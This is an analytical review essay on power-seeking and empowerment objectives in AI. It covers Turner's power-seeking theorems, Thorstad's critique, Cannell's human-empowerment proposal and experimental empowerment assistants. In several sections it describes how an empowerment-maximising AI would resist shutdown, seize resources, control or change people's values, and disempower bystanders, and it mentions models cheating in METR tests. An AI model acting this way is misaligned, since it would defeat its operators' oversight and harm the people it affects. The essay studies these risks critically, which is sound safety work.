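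Thorstad also objects to how the theorems count states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If there are two rooms outside and 99 states in Dreamland, the best of the 101 states is in Dreamland 98% of the time. Either designers can make an AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same. If the agent can treat those 99 states as one, the number of states no longer shows what it will prefer.

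*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests a possible reply, that an agent in the real world can bring about far more outcomes if it gains power. This reply works only if the AI cares about the differences between those outcomes. The argument then depends on which goals AI systems are likely to have, and we can't determine that by counting states.

Finally, Thorstad argues that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder creates many more arrangements that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime. An AI trained on reasonably good examples might be just as unlikely to end up with the rearranged values.

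Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the theory beyond optimal policies to any decision procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. This addresses the objection that real agents are never optimal, but the theory still compares an agent with versions of itself that have different goals. In an online exchange, Elstner accepts this limit on Turner's work and points to later work by Victoria Krakovna that seems to apply more directly to particular agents.

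Thorstad also argues that language models understand morality well enough to be much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it will do when a shortcut would help it reach its goal. In METR's tests, asking a model not to cheat didn't make it cheat less often.

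Thorstad's criticism is a strong objection to the claim that almost any AI will try to take over, but it does not settle whether a particular AI with a particular goal would.

### When power is the final goal

Much of this dispute is about what goals an AI is likely to have. A designer who builds an agent to maximise its own empowerment has already settled that question. The agent pursues power by definition and, unlike Thorstad outside the bank, has no other values to restrain it.

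Suppose the agent can bring about any of 1,024 outcomes, which gives it 10 bits of empowerment. If there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off whatever it does, its empowerment falls to 0.9 × 10 = 9 bits. Disabling the off switch would gain it 1 bit, more than the 0.9 bits it would gain by doubling the number of outcomes with the switch still working. The agent therefore has a reason to resist shutdown even if it expects its operators to leave it running.

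The agent also gains by taking resources. Suppose it shares a factory with people, and each side controls eight of the 16 on/off switches for the machines. The agent has 8 bits of empowerment from its own switches and would have 16 if it took the rest. Each additional switch doubles the number of outcomes and so adds one bit, however many switches the agent already has, which means there is no point at which it has enough, even with the logarithm in the formula.

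Some of Thorstad's points still apply. An agent might keep people around if it could achieve more through them, but it would then have a reason to control them. It might also prefer Dreamland to the real world if Dreamland offered more distinguishable states within its horizon. Even then, it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching off the computer that runs Dreamland.

### Does universal AI maximise empowerment?

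In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that an ideally intelligent agent may inherently seek power, even when its objective is reward. Their argument concerns AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-seeking agent, and Self-AIXI, a version that learns partly by predicting its own actions instead of planning through every possible future.

Self-AIXI combines many candidate policies into a mixture, ζ. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to its objective that measures how far ζ is from the best policy, π*. They then relate this term to variational empowerment, the lower bound on empowerment that a program gets by guessing an agent's actions from their results:

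variational empowerment = empowerment − expected sum of KL(π*, ζ)

The sum runs over the steps up to the horizon. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and the subtracted term shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent maximises its variational empowerment, and that AIXI, which Self-AIXI comes to match, also maximises empowerment.

Only part of this argument is proved. Catt and colleagues had already proved in 2023 that, under suitable conditions, Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. The split into empowerment minus a gap is also valid algebra, because the bound is always below the true value by the amount that the guesses are wrong. The link between the two depends on an interpretation, because Hayashi and Takahashi treat an agent's policy as if it were the probability of its actions given their results. Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin to choose between two rooms.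 Its policy gives each room a probability of 1/2, but given the room it ended up in, the probability that it chose that room is 1.

Even if one accepts this interpretation, a gap of zero only makes the bound exact and doesn't make empowerment high. Suppose an agent learns that a dead end offers the best reward, so it goes there and stays. It can then predict its own actions perfectly and the gap disappears, but its empowerment is zero.

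Hayashi and Takahashi also argue, without relying on the equation, that an agent with an added drive for empowerment can seek power without needing it for anything else. If two regions offer the same short-term reward, a pure reward-seeker might be indifferent between them, but this agent will prefer the one where it has more control. They extend the concern to AI systems with apparently harmless objectives, such as an AI scientist that seeks the truth out of curiosity. Their work is theoretical and assumes unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show how strong such a drive would be in a real system.

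### Cannell's proposal to empower people

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, starts from the same convergence and asks what would happen if an AI maximised people's power instead of its own. His argument has four steps:

- In realistic environments, almost all long-term goals favour gaining power.
- A good approximation of empowerment will therefore be useful for building artificial general intelligence.
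- Such an AI will learn a model of the world that includes both itself and other agents.
- Its designers can then make it altruistic by having it calculate empowerment for other agents in the model instead of for itself.

On this view, a selfish AI and an altruistic one could share nearly all their machinery. Cannell compares the altruistic version to the golden rule, because it would do for a person what that person would want if they were selfish or sufficiently far-sighted. It wouldn't need a detailed model of human values, which Cannell considers an advantage because values change and errors in predicting them accumulate. He argues that power will be useful whatever people come to value.

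In the discussion below the post, he puts the central claim as a formula. Let V(w) be how much a person values a state of the world w, P(w) the person's power in that state, and β the discount factor. Then, for a wide class of values,

plans that maximise Σ βᵗP(wₜ) ≈ plans that maximise Σ βᵗV(wₜ), as β approaches 1

A very far-sighted AI could therefore use power in place of the person's unknown values and arrive at much the same plans.

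Cannell admits that convergence would make it hard to tell an altruistic AI from a selfish one by what they said or did. Both would begin by seeking power for themselves, the altruistic AI so that it could help people later. Cannell suggests examining an AI's internal workings and testing it in simulated worlds, where the difference might show sooner. The proposal therefore doesn't remove the danger of AI power-seeking, and people would have to tolerate some power-seeking without being sure of its purpose.

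### Power that people want to spend

The formula is also much stronger than anything Turner and colleagues prove. They prove that most goals favour keeping options open at certain choices, not that agents with those goals should keep them open forever.

Suppose a person stands in a hall with nine rooms. She can stay in the hall or enter a room, but she can't leave a room once she is in it. If each of these ten places is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 90% chance that she wants to enter a room. She has log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of empowerment in the hall and none in a room. An AI that maximises her empowerment will keep her in the hall for as long as it can. The problem gets worse if the AI looks further ahead, because every future step in the hall adds another 3.32 bits.

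Commenters gave more realistic examples. Charlie Steiner objected that an AI devoted to his power would oppose his using it up. Another commenter mentioned tourists who go deep into the ocean in a submarine and environmentalists who have themselves tied to a tree. People sometimes accept limits on themselves in order to commit to a decision. The same commenter cited an experiment in which an AI co-pilot that gave too much weight to human empowerment kept a simulated spacecraft hovering instead of letting the player land it.

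Cannell replies that the landing game is too short. If fuel were limited and the pilot had years of work to do on the ground, landing safely would be the best way to preserve the pilot's power. He also argues that when people seem to give up power, they are often only converting it into another kind, as when someone spends money on an evening with friends and strengthens their social ties. These replies cover cases in which people eventually regain the power they give up, but they don't apply to the person in the hall.

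Cannell accepts that some pleasures reduce a person's power, such as an expensive meal eaten at home alone. He would have the AI use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, which is why his title includes the word "almost". The AI could also discount the future at the same rate as the person it serves. But designers would then still have to learn some human values and decide where the short term ends. A commenter pointed out that a cutoff set too early would make the AI short-sighted, while one set too late would mean it never let people spend their money.

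The problem is smaller when choices are easy to undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. If the doors in the example opened from both sides, a far-sighted AI would have little reason to keep the person out of a room. The conflict is therefore greatest over permanent commitments, which include some of the most important decisions in people's lives.

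The hardest case in the discussion came from a commenter, JenniferRM, who imagined someone deciding to die after 500 years of a full life. Cannell agrees that an AI maximising that person's power would never want them to give up. He counts this in favour of his proposal because he believes a perfectly aligned AI would also prevent suicide. He describes a happy man who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray causes a brain tumour. The man's earlier self would have wanted someone to intervene, and most people in his position would rather stop suffering than die. This is a good argument for treating the tumour, but it doesn't cover someone whose decision has no such cause. Another commenter noted that several countries allow euthanasia.

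### Pressure to become more far-sighted

An AI could also reduce the conflict by changing what people want. Steiner compares changing one's values to water flowing downhill, and power to an ocean that too many rivers lead to. He says that people who pursue power forget what they originally valued. A generous person, a sadist and a machine that wants only paperclips could all end up wanting power for its own sake.

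Cannell answers that the AI would have no incentive to change anyone's long-term goals, since power is useful for all of them. He concedes that it might want people to discount the future less, and that without some way of preserving their identity it would want them to keep making sacrifices for the long term. But the formula also gives the AI no reason to protect those goals. An AI that maximises the power of a person who plans to give away a fortune would do better by its objective if she lost interest in giving it away.

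Another commenter asked how the formula would distinguish an AI that earns money on Monday and gives it to a person on Tuesday from one that spends Monday making the person want more power. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people could produce wealth more efficiently than a brainwashed person. That may be true, but the AI could both produce the wealth and change what the person wants, and a person who never spends the wealth keeps more power than one who does.

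Cannell accepts some large changes to human life. He expects that the AI would eventually want people to upload their minds to computers and might want the biological population to shrink. If it served only a few particular people, it might try to end reproduction. He thinks the human values that differ most from empowerment are also the most likely to change anyway. A commenter replied that these values determine whether the future is worth having. People care how their values change, even if some change is inevitable.

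### Control without understanding

Channel capacity can also overstate how much power a person has. One commenter imagined an AI that gives someone a machine that scrambles whatever they type and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. If the keyboard has 32 keys and each sequence of 20 keystrokes leads to a different universe, the person has 100 bits of empowerment but can't choose a good universe on purpose.

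Cannell's post suggests how to rule out the scrambling machine. In his example, some string of characters would give whoever typed it into the internet today billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Nobody can work out which string, so a sensible measure shouldn't treat people as if they already had the money. Turner and colleagues make the same point about winning lottery tickets, and define a version of POWER that uses the policy an agent knows instead of the best possible one. The machine would give the person hardly any power under such a measure.

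This correction doesn't protect people from mistakes. The same commenter remarked that people might want to be unable to destroy the sun with a typo. A clearly labelled button for destroying the sun would add to a person's power under either measure, because the person would understand what it does. People give up such abilities because they know they make mistakes and that power can corrupt them. An AI that maximised their power would have a reason to give those abilities back.

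Cannell expects that people could correct the AI, because an AI built to empower them would also give them power over itself. He therefore sees no need to design it separately to accept correction. But the AI would resist corrections that reduced people's own power, and fixing the problems described above would require such corrections.

The AI must also decide whom to empower. Cannell leaves open whether it would empower only people or also animals, aliens and even the Earth as a whole, depending on how broadly it recognises agents. One commenter did not know how they would empower a pet turtle, even with a trillion dollars to spend. With several people, the AI would also need a way to add up their power, since some could use it to dominate others.

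### Maximising diversity instead

A counter-proposal would have the AI maximise the diversity of states in the universe. Such an AI would have no reason to make people wait in order to keep their options open. If nine people are standing in the hall, an AI that maximises their power would keep them all there, whereas one that maximises diversity would prefer each person to be in a different room. Measured as the entropy of a randomly chosen person's location, diversity is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, when they are spread out and zero when they are all in the hall. The diversity-maximising AI would also have a reason to oppose turning everyone into the same power-hungry person.

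But the score wouldn't depend on who went into which room, and leaving a room empty would lower it even if that room were a torture chamber. Cannell's AI would at least aim to keep the person able to choose, whereas an AI that maximised diversity could assign people to rooms by force. It might also do without people, because random patterns of matter can be more varied than any society unless the designer decides which differences count.

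## Assistants trained to increase one person's empowerment

Several research groups have built assistants that try to increase a person's empowerment instead of working out what the person wants. Cannell expects power to serve almost any long-term goal, and experiments with these assistants test that idea on a small scale. The assistants helped people land a simulated spacecraft and gave programmers suggestions that most of the programmers preferred. But the tasks were short, and most of the assistants maximised something easier to calculate than empowerment. Even an assistant that maximised empowerment itself could give people a lot of control over things they don't care about.

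### Three quantities in place of three laws

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws: a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey people unless this would cause harm, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other laws. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) object that to follow these laws, a robot would have to understand words such as "harm", which even courts argue about. They propose three quantities that a robot could calculate instead. Each is a channel capacity from the possible actions of a person or robot to the later sensor readings of a person or robot.

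| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Intended behaviour | Closest law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot empowerment | Robot's | Robot's | Keeps working and avoids getting trapped | Protect yourself |
| Human empowerment | Person's | Person's | Removes dangers and obstacles, and stays out of the way | Prevent harm |
| Transfer empowerment | Person's | Robot's | Stays within reach and reacts predictably | Obey |

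In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path but can't damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam so the person can pass. If the person is too far away to reach the beam within the time horizon used to calculate empowerment, blocking it doesn't increase their empowerment.

Increasing the robot's own empowerment can work against the person. Salge and Polani simulated a robot that shuts down whenever someone comes close. Shutting down leaves it with zero empowerment, so it has a reason to keep away from people. Similarly, a companion character in a computer game avoided the player's line of fire because it assumed that the player was equally likely to take any action, including shooting it. It was less inclined to flee once its designers had it assume that the player would not kill it.

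Salge and Polani add transfer empowerment to keep the robot nearby, but it measures how much the person influences the robot, not whether the robot obeys. Suppose a person can tell a robot to go left or right. A robot that always obeys and a robot that always does the opposite both give the person 1 bit of transfer empowerment.

Asimov's laws also have an order of priority, whereas the game companion maximised a weighted sum of three quantities. With equal weights, a robot would reduce a person's empowerment by 3 bits to increase its own by 4. Salge and Polani describe their simulations as proof of principle and do not claim that the three quantities fully account for ethical behaviour.

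### A cheap estimate and a lunar lander

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested human empowerment with real users. Their assistant maximises

reward = general reward + c × human empowerment

The general reward covers things that don't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of empowerment.

Calculating empowerment takes too long for an assistant that has to learn while someone is using it. For their user study, Du and colleagues therefore simulated ten random sequences of actions from each state and used the variance of the final positions as a rough substitute. Two equally likely end points 10 metres apart have a variance of 25, while eight spaced 1 metre apart have a variance of only 5.25. The first situation therefore scores higher, although it offers 1 bit of choice and the second offers 3. Like path entropy, the variance includes random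 variation that nobody controls, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes equal noise everywhere.

The first experiment compared empowerment with goal inference, in which an assistant guesses a person's goal from their movements. A simulated person stood in the centre of a grid, surrounded by four blocks that only the assistant could move. The table shows how often the person reached the goal over 100 trials and how many steps the successful trials took.

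| Assistant | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all cells | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Maximises the proxy | 100% | 6.7 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no more evidence, and neither made progress. An empowerment-based assistant would move the block to give the person more options, but it took longer to help because it didn't know which way the person wanted to go. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is better when the list of possible goals is short and correct.

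In the user study, 20 people played a game in which they steered a spacecraft to a landing site. A co-pilot could override a player's action if it rated another action much higher. The co-pilot could observe the craft's movements and the player's last 20 actions, but not the site. Each person played 50 rounds with a co-pilot rewarded for successful landings and 50 with one that also received the empowerment bonus. The bonus raised the average success rate from 17% to 33% (p < 0.0001).

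The bonus led the co-pilot to slow and stabilise the craft, which made it easier to steer, though players said they had less control over the side thrusters. On a seven-point scale, players rated their control over the craft 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. The study is good evidence that the bonus improved landings, but weaker evidence that it made people feel more in control. Because the player and co-pilot steered the same craft, the proxy measured how controllable the craft was, but not how much of that control the player had.

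### Learning how much a person's actions matter

The variance of simulated futures becomes a poor guide in more complicated environments. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use effective empowerment instead, which measures the influence that a person has when they act as they usually do:

effective empowerment = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

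Here aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the current state, s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later, and γ is the discount factor.

To estimate this quantity, Myers and colleagues train neural networks to distinguish states that really followed a situation from states that came from elsewhere in the recorded experience. One network takes the person's action into account and another ignores it. The difference between their scores approximates, apart from a constant,

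log₂ [P(later state | situation, both agents' actions) / P(later state | situation, assistant's action)]

Suppose a person standing in a doorway ends up in the kitchen 40% of the time, but 80% of the time if she turns left. If she turns left and reaches the kitchen, the assistant receives a reward of log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1 bit. The average of these rewards is the mutual information in the formula. The assistant learns to maximise the rewards with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

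Myers and colleagues prove that, for an assistant that looks far enough ahead,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where β measures how consistently the person chooses better actions and e is about 2.72. If effective empowerment quadruples, the guaranteed minimum for the person's average reward doubles. The average is over many possible goals, and the proof assumes that no state is more likely than another to matter and that every state is reachable. It doesn't guarantee that the assistant will help a particular person with a particular goal.

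The researchers tested the method in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The assistant played alongside a program trained to imitate human players. The table gives the average scores.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
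| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in all three kitchens, but the competition was weak. In the cramped room, an assistant that acted at random beat both older methods. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues describe this as following the partner's lead. The behavior also shows that increasing the effect of someone's actions can differ from finishing their task quickly.

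### Writing only what is predictable

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to repair the part the assistant guessed wrong. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable text and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

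To create a training example, Empower takes an existing program and cuts it at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of each token that actually comes next. Empower keeps the longest stretch that satisfies

−log₂ P(stretch | program so far) < η

and trains the assistant to suggest exactly that stretch. The threshold η limits the total surprise, in bits. The table shows an example with six tokens.

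| Next token | Probability | Surprise | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.03 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 2 | 95% | 0.07 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 3 | 90% | 0.15 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 4 | 50% | 1 bit | 1.26 bits |
| 5 | 50% | 1 bit | 2.26 bits |
| 6 | 25% | 2 bits | 4.26 bits |

With η = 0.32, the assistant learns to stop after the third token. With η = 4, it continues to the fifth.

The model that estimates the probabilities is given the code written so far but not the problem that the program is meant to solve. If it were also given the problem, it might be able to predict even the programmer's main decisions.

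Entropy is linked to empowerment because the mutual information between a programmer's next token and the later text can't exceed the entropy of that token. If the token is easy to predict, typing it would give the programmer little influence over the later text, so the assistant may as well type it. Ellis and colleagues estimate the entropy from a single sample, using the surprise of the token that appears in the program.

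However, a surprising token isn't necessarily important. Choosing among eight equally likely names for a variable carries 3 bits, and the name affects all the later text that uses it, but the program does the same thing either way. Choosing between "less than" and "less than or equal to" carries at most 1 bit and can decide whether the program works. If the model is confident about the wrong one, the assistant will make that choice for the programmer.

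### Results with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained three assistants on solutions to 4,138 programming problems. Language models wrote these solutions, although the method is meant to learn from human text. Another language model then played the programmer on 554 new problems. In each round, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and wrote up to ten tokens of its own.

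The researchers compared Empower with the same assistants before training, with and without a limit on the length of their suggestions. They also compared it with assistants trained to write the next 10 or 20 tokens, or a random number up to 30. With Google's Gemma 3 as the programmer, about 17% to 18% of programs passed all their tests when Empower assisted, compared with 7% to 10% for the best alternative. With Meta's Llama 3.3 as the programmer, 22% to 28% passed with Empower, compared with 17% to 20% for the best alternative. The smallest gain, from 19.8% to 21.8%, was within the margin of error.

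With Llama 3.3, the programmer accepted suggestions more often from untrained assistants limited to ten tokens, but solved fewer problems with them. Ellis and colleagues therefore also used a score that gives each correct program

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

points. A correct program that required reading 400 tokens and writing 200 earns 0.87. Empower came first on this score with both simulated programmers.

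According to the 2025 abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% over an assistant trained to imitate the programmer. Only one of the six comparisons with the 20-token version shows a gain of about that size, from 9.7% to 28.2%. The gains in the other five range from 31% to 151%. The ICML 2026 abstract no longer includes the 192% figure.

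The simulated programmer couldn't change earlier code, so it couldn't repair a bad suggestion after accepting it. This probably favoured a cautious assistant. The comparisons didn't include a programmer working alone, so the results show that Empower was better than other assistants but not that it was better than no assistant.

### The study with 18 programmers

Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to solve one of two short Python problems. One involved moving a player around a grid with lava, and the other involved simulating a keyboard with special keys. Participants worked for 25 minutes without help and then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants. Neither they nor the researcher knew which assistant came first.

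Both assistants used Meta's Llama 3.1 model. One had Empower training with η = 4, and the other went without it and was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Ellis and colleagues chose these two because people in a pilot study tended to prefer them to the other versions. The simulations had used η = 0.32, so the Empower assistant in this study was trained to guess much further ahead.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
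|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred Empower. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, which gives the probability that at least 14 people would choose Empower if everyone chose by coin toss. A two-sided test, which also allows for a preference for the other assistant, gives 0.03. With so few people, the true share who prefer Empower could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 94%. If two of the 14 had chosen the other assistant, the one-sided p-value would have been 0.12. The difference in relevance was not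 significant (p = 0.24).

Participants accepted Empower's suggestions 31% more often than the other assistant's, but the difference was only 1.9 percentage points, and they still rejected more than nine in ten. Because Empower made fewer suggestions, each person accepted roughly 17 of them, compared with 21 from the other assistant. The p-value of 0.0002 for the difference in acceptance rates is about what a test gives if it treats the nearly 10,000 suggestions as independent. The suggestions were made to only 18 people with different habits, so the real uncertainty is greater.

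The study was large enough to detect a strong preference between the two assistants, and it found one, but it can't show why people had that preference. Empower interrupted less often and wrote less each time, which people might like regardless of where the suggestions stopped. Comparing Empower with an assistant that made suggestions just as rarely and kept them just as short, but stopped at arbitrary points, would separate these explanations. The study also didn't compare Empower with assistants trained to write a fixed number of tokens.

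These measures also don't show whether people gained more control over their work. Participants had already spent 25 minutes on the problem, and the reported results don't show whether they solved it faster or better. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that optimising AI for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's empowerment in the long term. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only competitive programming problems and that working on ordinary software may require a better estimate of what programmers will write.

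### Options that nobody wants

An assistant can also increase a person's empowerment by giving them useless options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves this with a simple example. A person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. The assistant can let the person pursue these goals or give them a board with seven switches that don't affect any goal, but not both.

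With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each of three steps, which gives 8³, or 512, possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. If the assistant helps instead, the person can reach any of four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 histories and 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore provides the board, and the person can't reach any goal. The difference grows without limit as the board gets more switches or the person gets more steps.

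Measuring how clearly the outcome reflects the person's goal would rule out the board, but it allows a different failure. Suppose an interface achieves whichever of two goals the person pursues 90% of the time. If someone rewires it so that each goal produces the other's result, the mutual information between goal and outcome stays the same, although the person now succeeds only 10% of the time. The robot that always does the opposite of its orders would score well for the same reason.

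Ruiz-Serra and colleagues get positive guarantees only from a measure of attainment, which is based on how likely the person would be to achieve each goal on a list if they pursued it. The designer has to supply that list, but one of the main attractions of empowerment was that it avoided assumptions about people's goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of these measures is a safe objective by itself.

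Useless options may distract the assistant less in ordinary situations. In 1,000 randomly generated environments, the state where outcomes revealed the most about the person's goal also ranked near the top for empowerment. But every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, so none of the options were useless.

Empower has little opportunity to exploit this weakness because it learns from fixed examples and doesn't search for actions that raise a score. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an assistant able to search for such actions would also behave well.

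### Commitments and mistaken models of people

An assistant that maximises empowerment may stop people from giving up options, as Cannell's critics objected. One critic's example, the hovering co-pilot, comes from tests in which Du and colleagues set the empowerment bonus so high that it overrode the player. Myers and colleagues give the example of having a child, which leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday but which an assistant should not discourage.

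Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, so that the assistant could help with a specific goal once it was clear. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a version in which the assistant pursues its user's inferred goals as long as people's overall power does not fall in the long run. Both approaches again require the assistant to infer what people want. Empower avoids the problem more simply, because the programmer can reject any suggestion, but a co-pilot or a robot that acts on its own doesn't offer the same protection.

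Looking further ahead does not always help. Salge and Polani note that environmental laws restrict what people can do now to prevent damage later, and that an assistant with a short horizon would miss this benefit. A longer horizon would let the assistant account for the benefit, but would also give it more reason to oppose a permanent commitment.

The assistant's model of the person can also change its behaviour. Suppose someone always walks straight to a lift. Her next action is certain, so its entropy is zero, and so is her effective empowerment. An assistant that maximises this quantity gains nothing at that moment by clearing a box from her path. If it considers its user equally likely to take the lift or the stairs, keeping both routes clear can be worth 1 bit. The value of the same help therefore depends on whether the assistant models one predictable person or several people with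 different goals.

Myers and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs access to the person's actions, which may be hard to observe, and that they tested it only with simulated people. They also warn that an assistant able to restrict what it observes could exploit the reward, much as an agent could with a delusion box.

An assistant could also give people power that lasts only while the assistant keeps working. *A Fair Objective* suggests having the assistant account for the chance that it will break down when it makes plans, so that it has less reason to make people depend on it. None of these remedies protects people whom the assistant leaves out of its calculation, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) finds that helping one user can reduce a bystander's empowerment.

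## Protecting the power of many people at once

An assistant that gives one person more options can leave another with fewer. In small simulated worlds, assistants that served a single user reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have proposed an objective that covers everyone an AI affects and gives the most weight to people with the least power. The objective ignores options that serve no goal and allows for human mistakes. But someone has to supply a list of possible goals and a model of human behaviour, and the formula can give a world a higher score for having fewer people.

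### How a bystander loses out

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. This makes it harder for the manager's colleagues to meet, but the assistant's objective doesn't account for them.

To measure such effects, the researchers built Disempower-Grid, a family of 5 × 5 grids with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each head for a goal cell, and when either reaches it, a new goal appears elsewhere. Boxes block their way, and only the assistant can move boxes.

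The researchers trained assistants with two objectives. One kind maximised the user's effective empowerment, which they estimated from how much the user's next action affected where the user would be three steps later. The other kind inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The researchers then calculated

disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a random assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

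adding up empowerment over a whole episode. The table shows how often the result was positive, in 100 random layouts per row.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

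The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. The researchers suggest that a goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and so freezes the bystander. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment has less reason to intervene, because the empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random.

The assistants also harmed bystanders less directly. One, which could push boxes but not pull them back, pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another never freed a bystander who was trapped in a corner, because the user's goals never appeared there.

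The table shows how common losses were, but not how large. Since any loss counts, chance alone could produce rates near 50%, so the 96% is much stronger evidence than the figures in the first two rows. The baseline is an assistant that acts at random rather than no assistant. In the last row, a random assistant would sometimes freeze the bystander too, which makes the trained assistants look better than they would if compared with no assistant.

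The researchers tried one remedy, an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward by reaching goals, but the user earned significantly less. The researchers acknowledge that they had no principled way to weight the two people, and that the assistant would need to know what actions each bystander could take.

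### Groups in which every agent seeks empowerment

Agents that share a world can also end up with unequal power when no assistant is involved. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, simulated agents that each maximise their own empowerment and treat the others' actions as noise. For an agent that can push a system in one direction, empowerment is then

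½ log₂(1 + signal / (noise + interference))

where the signal is the strength of the agent's own influence and the interference is the strength of everyone else's. With a signal of 15 and noise of 1, an agent on its own has 2 bits. If another agent adds interference of 4, this falls to 1 bit. Each agent's best strategy depends on the others', so the program adjusts them in turn until none can gain by changing its own.

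When Shah and colleagues joined two pendulum-like agents with a tendon, a stronger agent dominated a weaker one, while agents of similar strength cooperated. The researchers also tested 125 agents in a standard model of flocking, in which agents usually end up heading the same way. Agents that maximised their own empowerment instead split into two bands moving in opposite directions.

An agent in this framework can also be altruistic, meaning it maximises the empowerment of one other agent that the designer has chosen. This definition doesn't settle what an agent should do when several others have competing claims. Heitzig and Potham address that problem.

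### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace channel capacity with a measure of how many goals a person could achieve. They call the AI system a robot, though it need not have a body. The robot doesn't try to guess what a person wants. For every goal on a list of possible goals, it estimates how likely the person would be to reach that goal if they pursued it. A goal is any set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the person is at home. The person's power, in bits, is

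W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

where V(g) is the probability of reaching goal g and the sum runs over the whole list.

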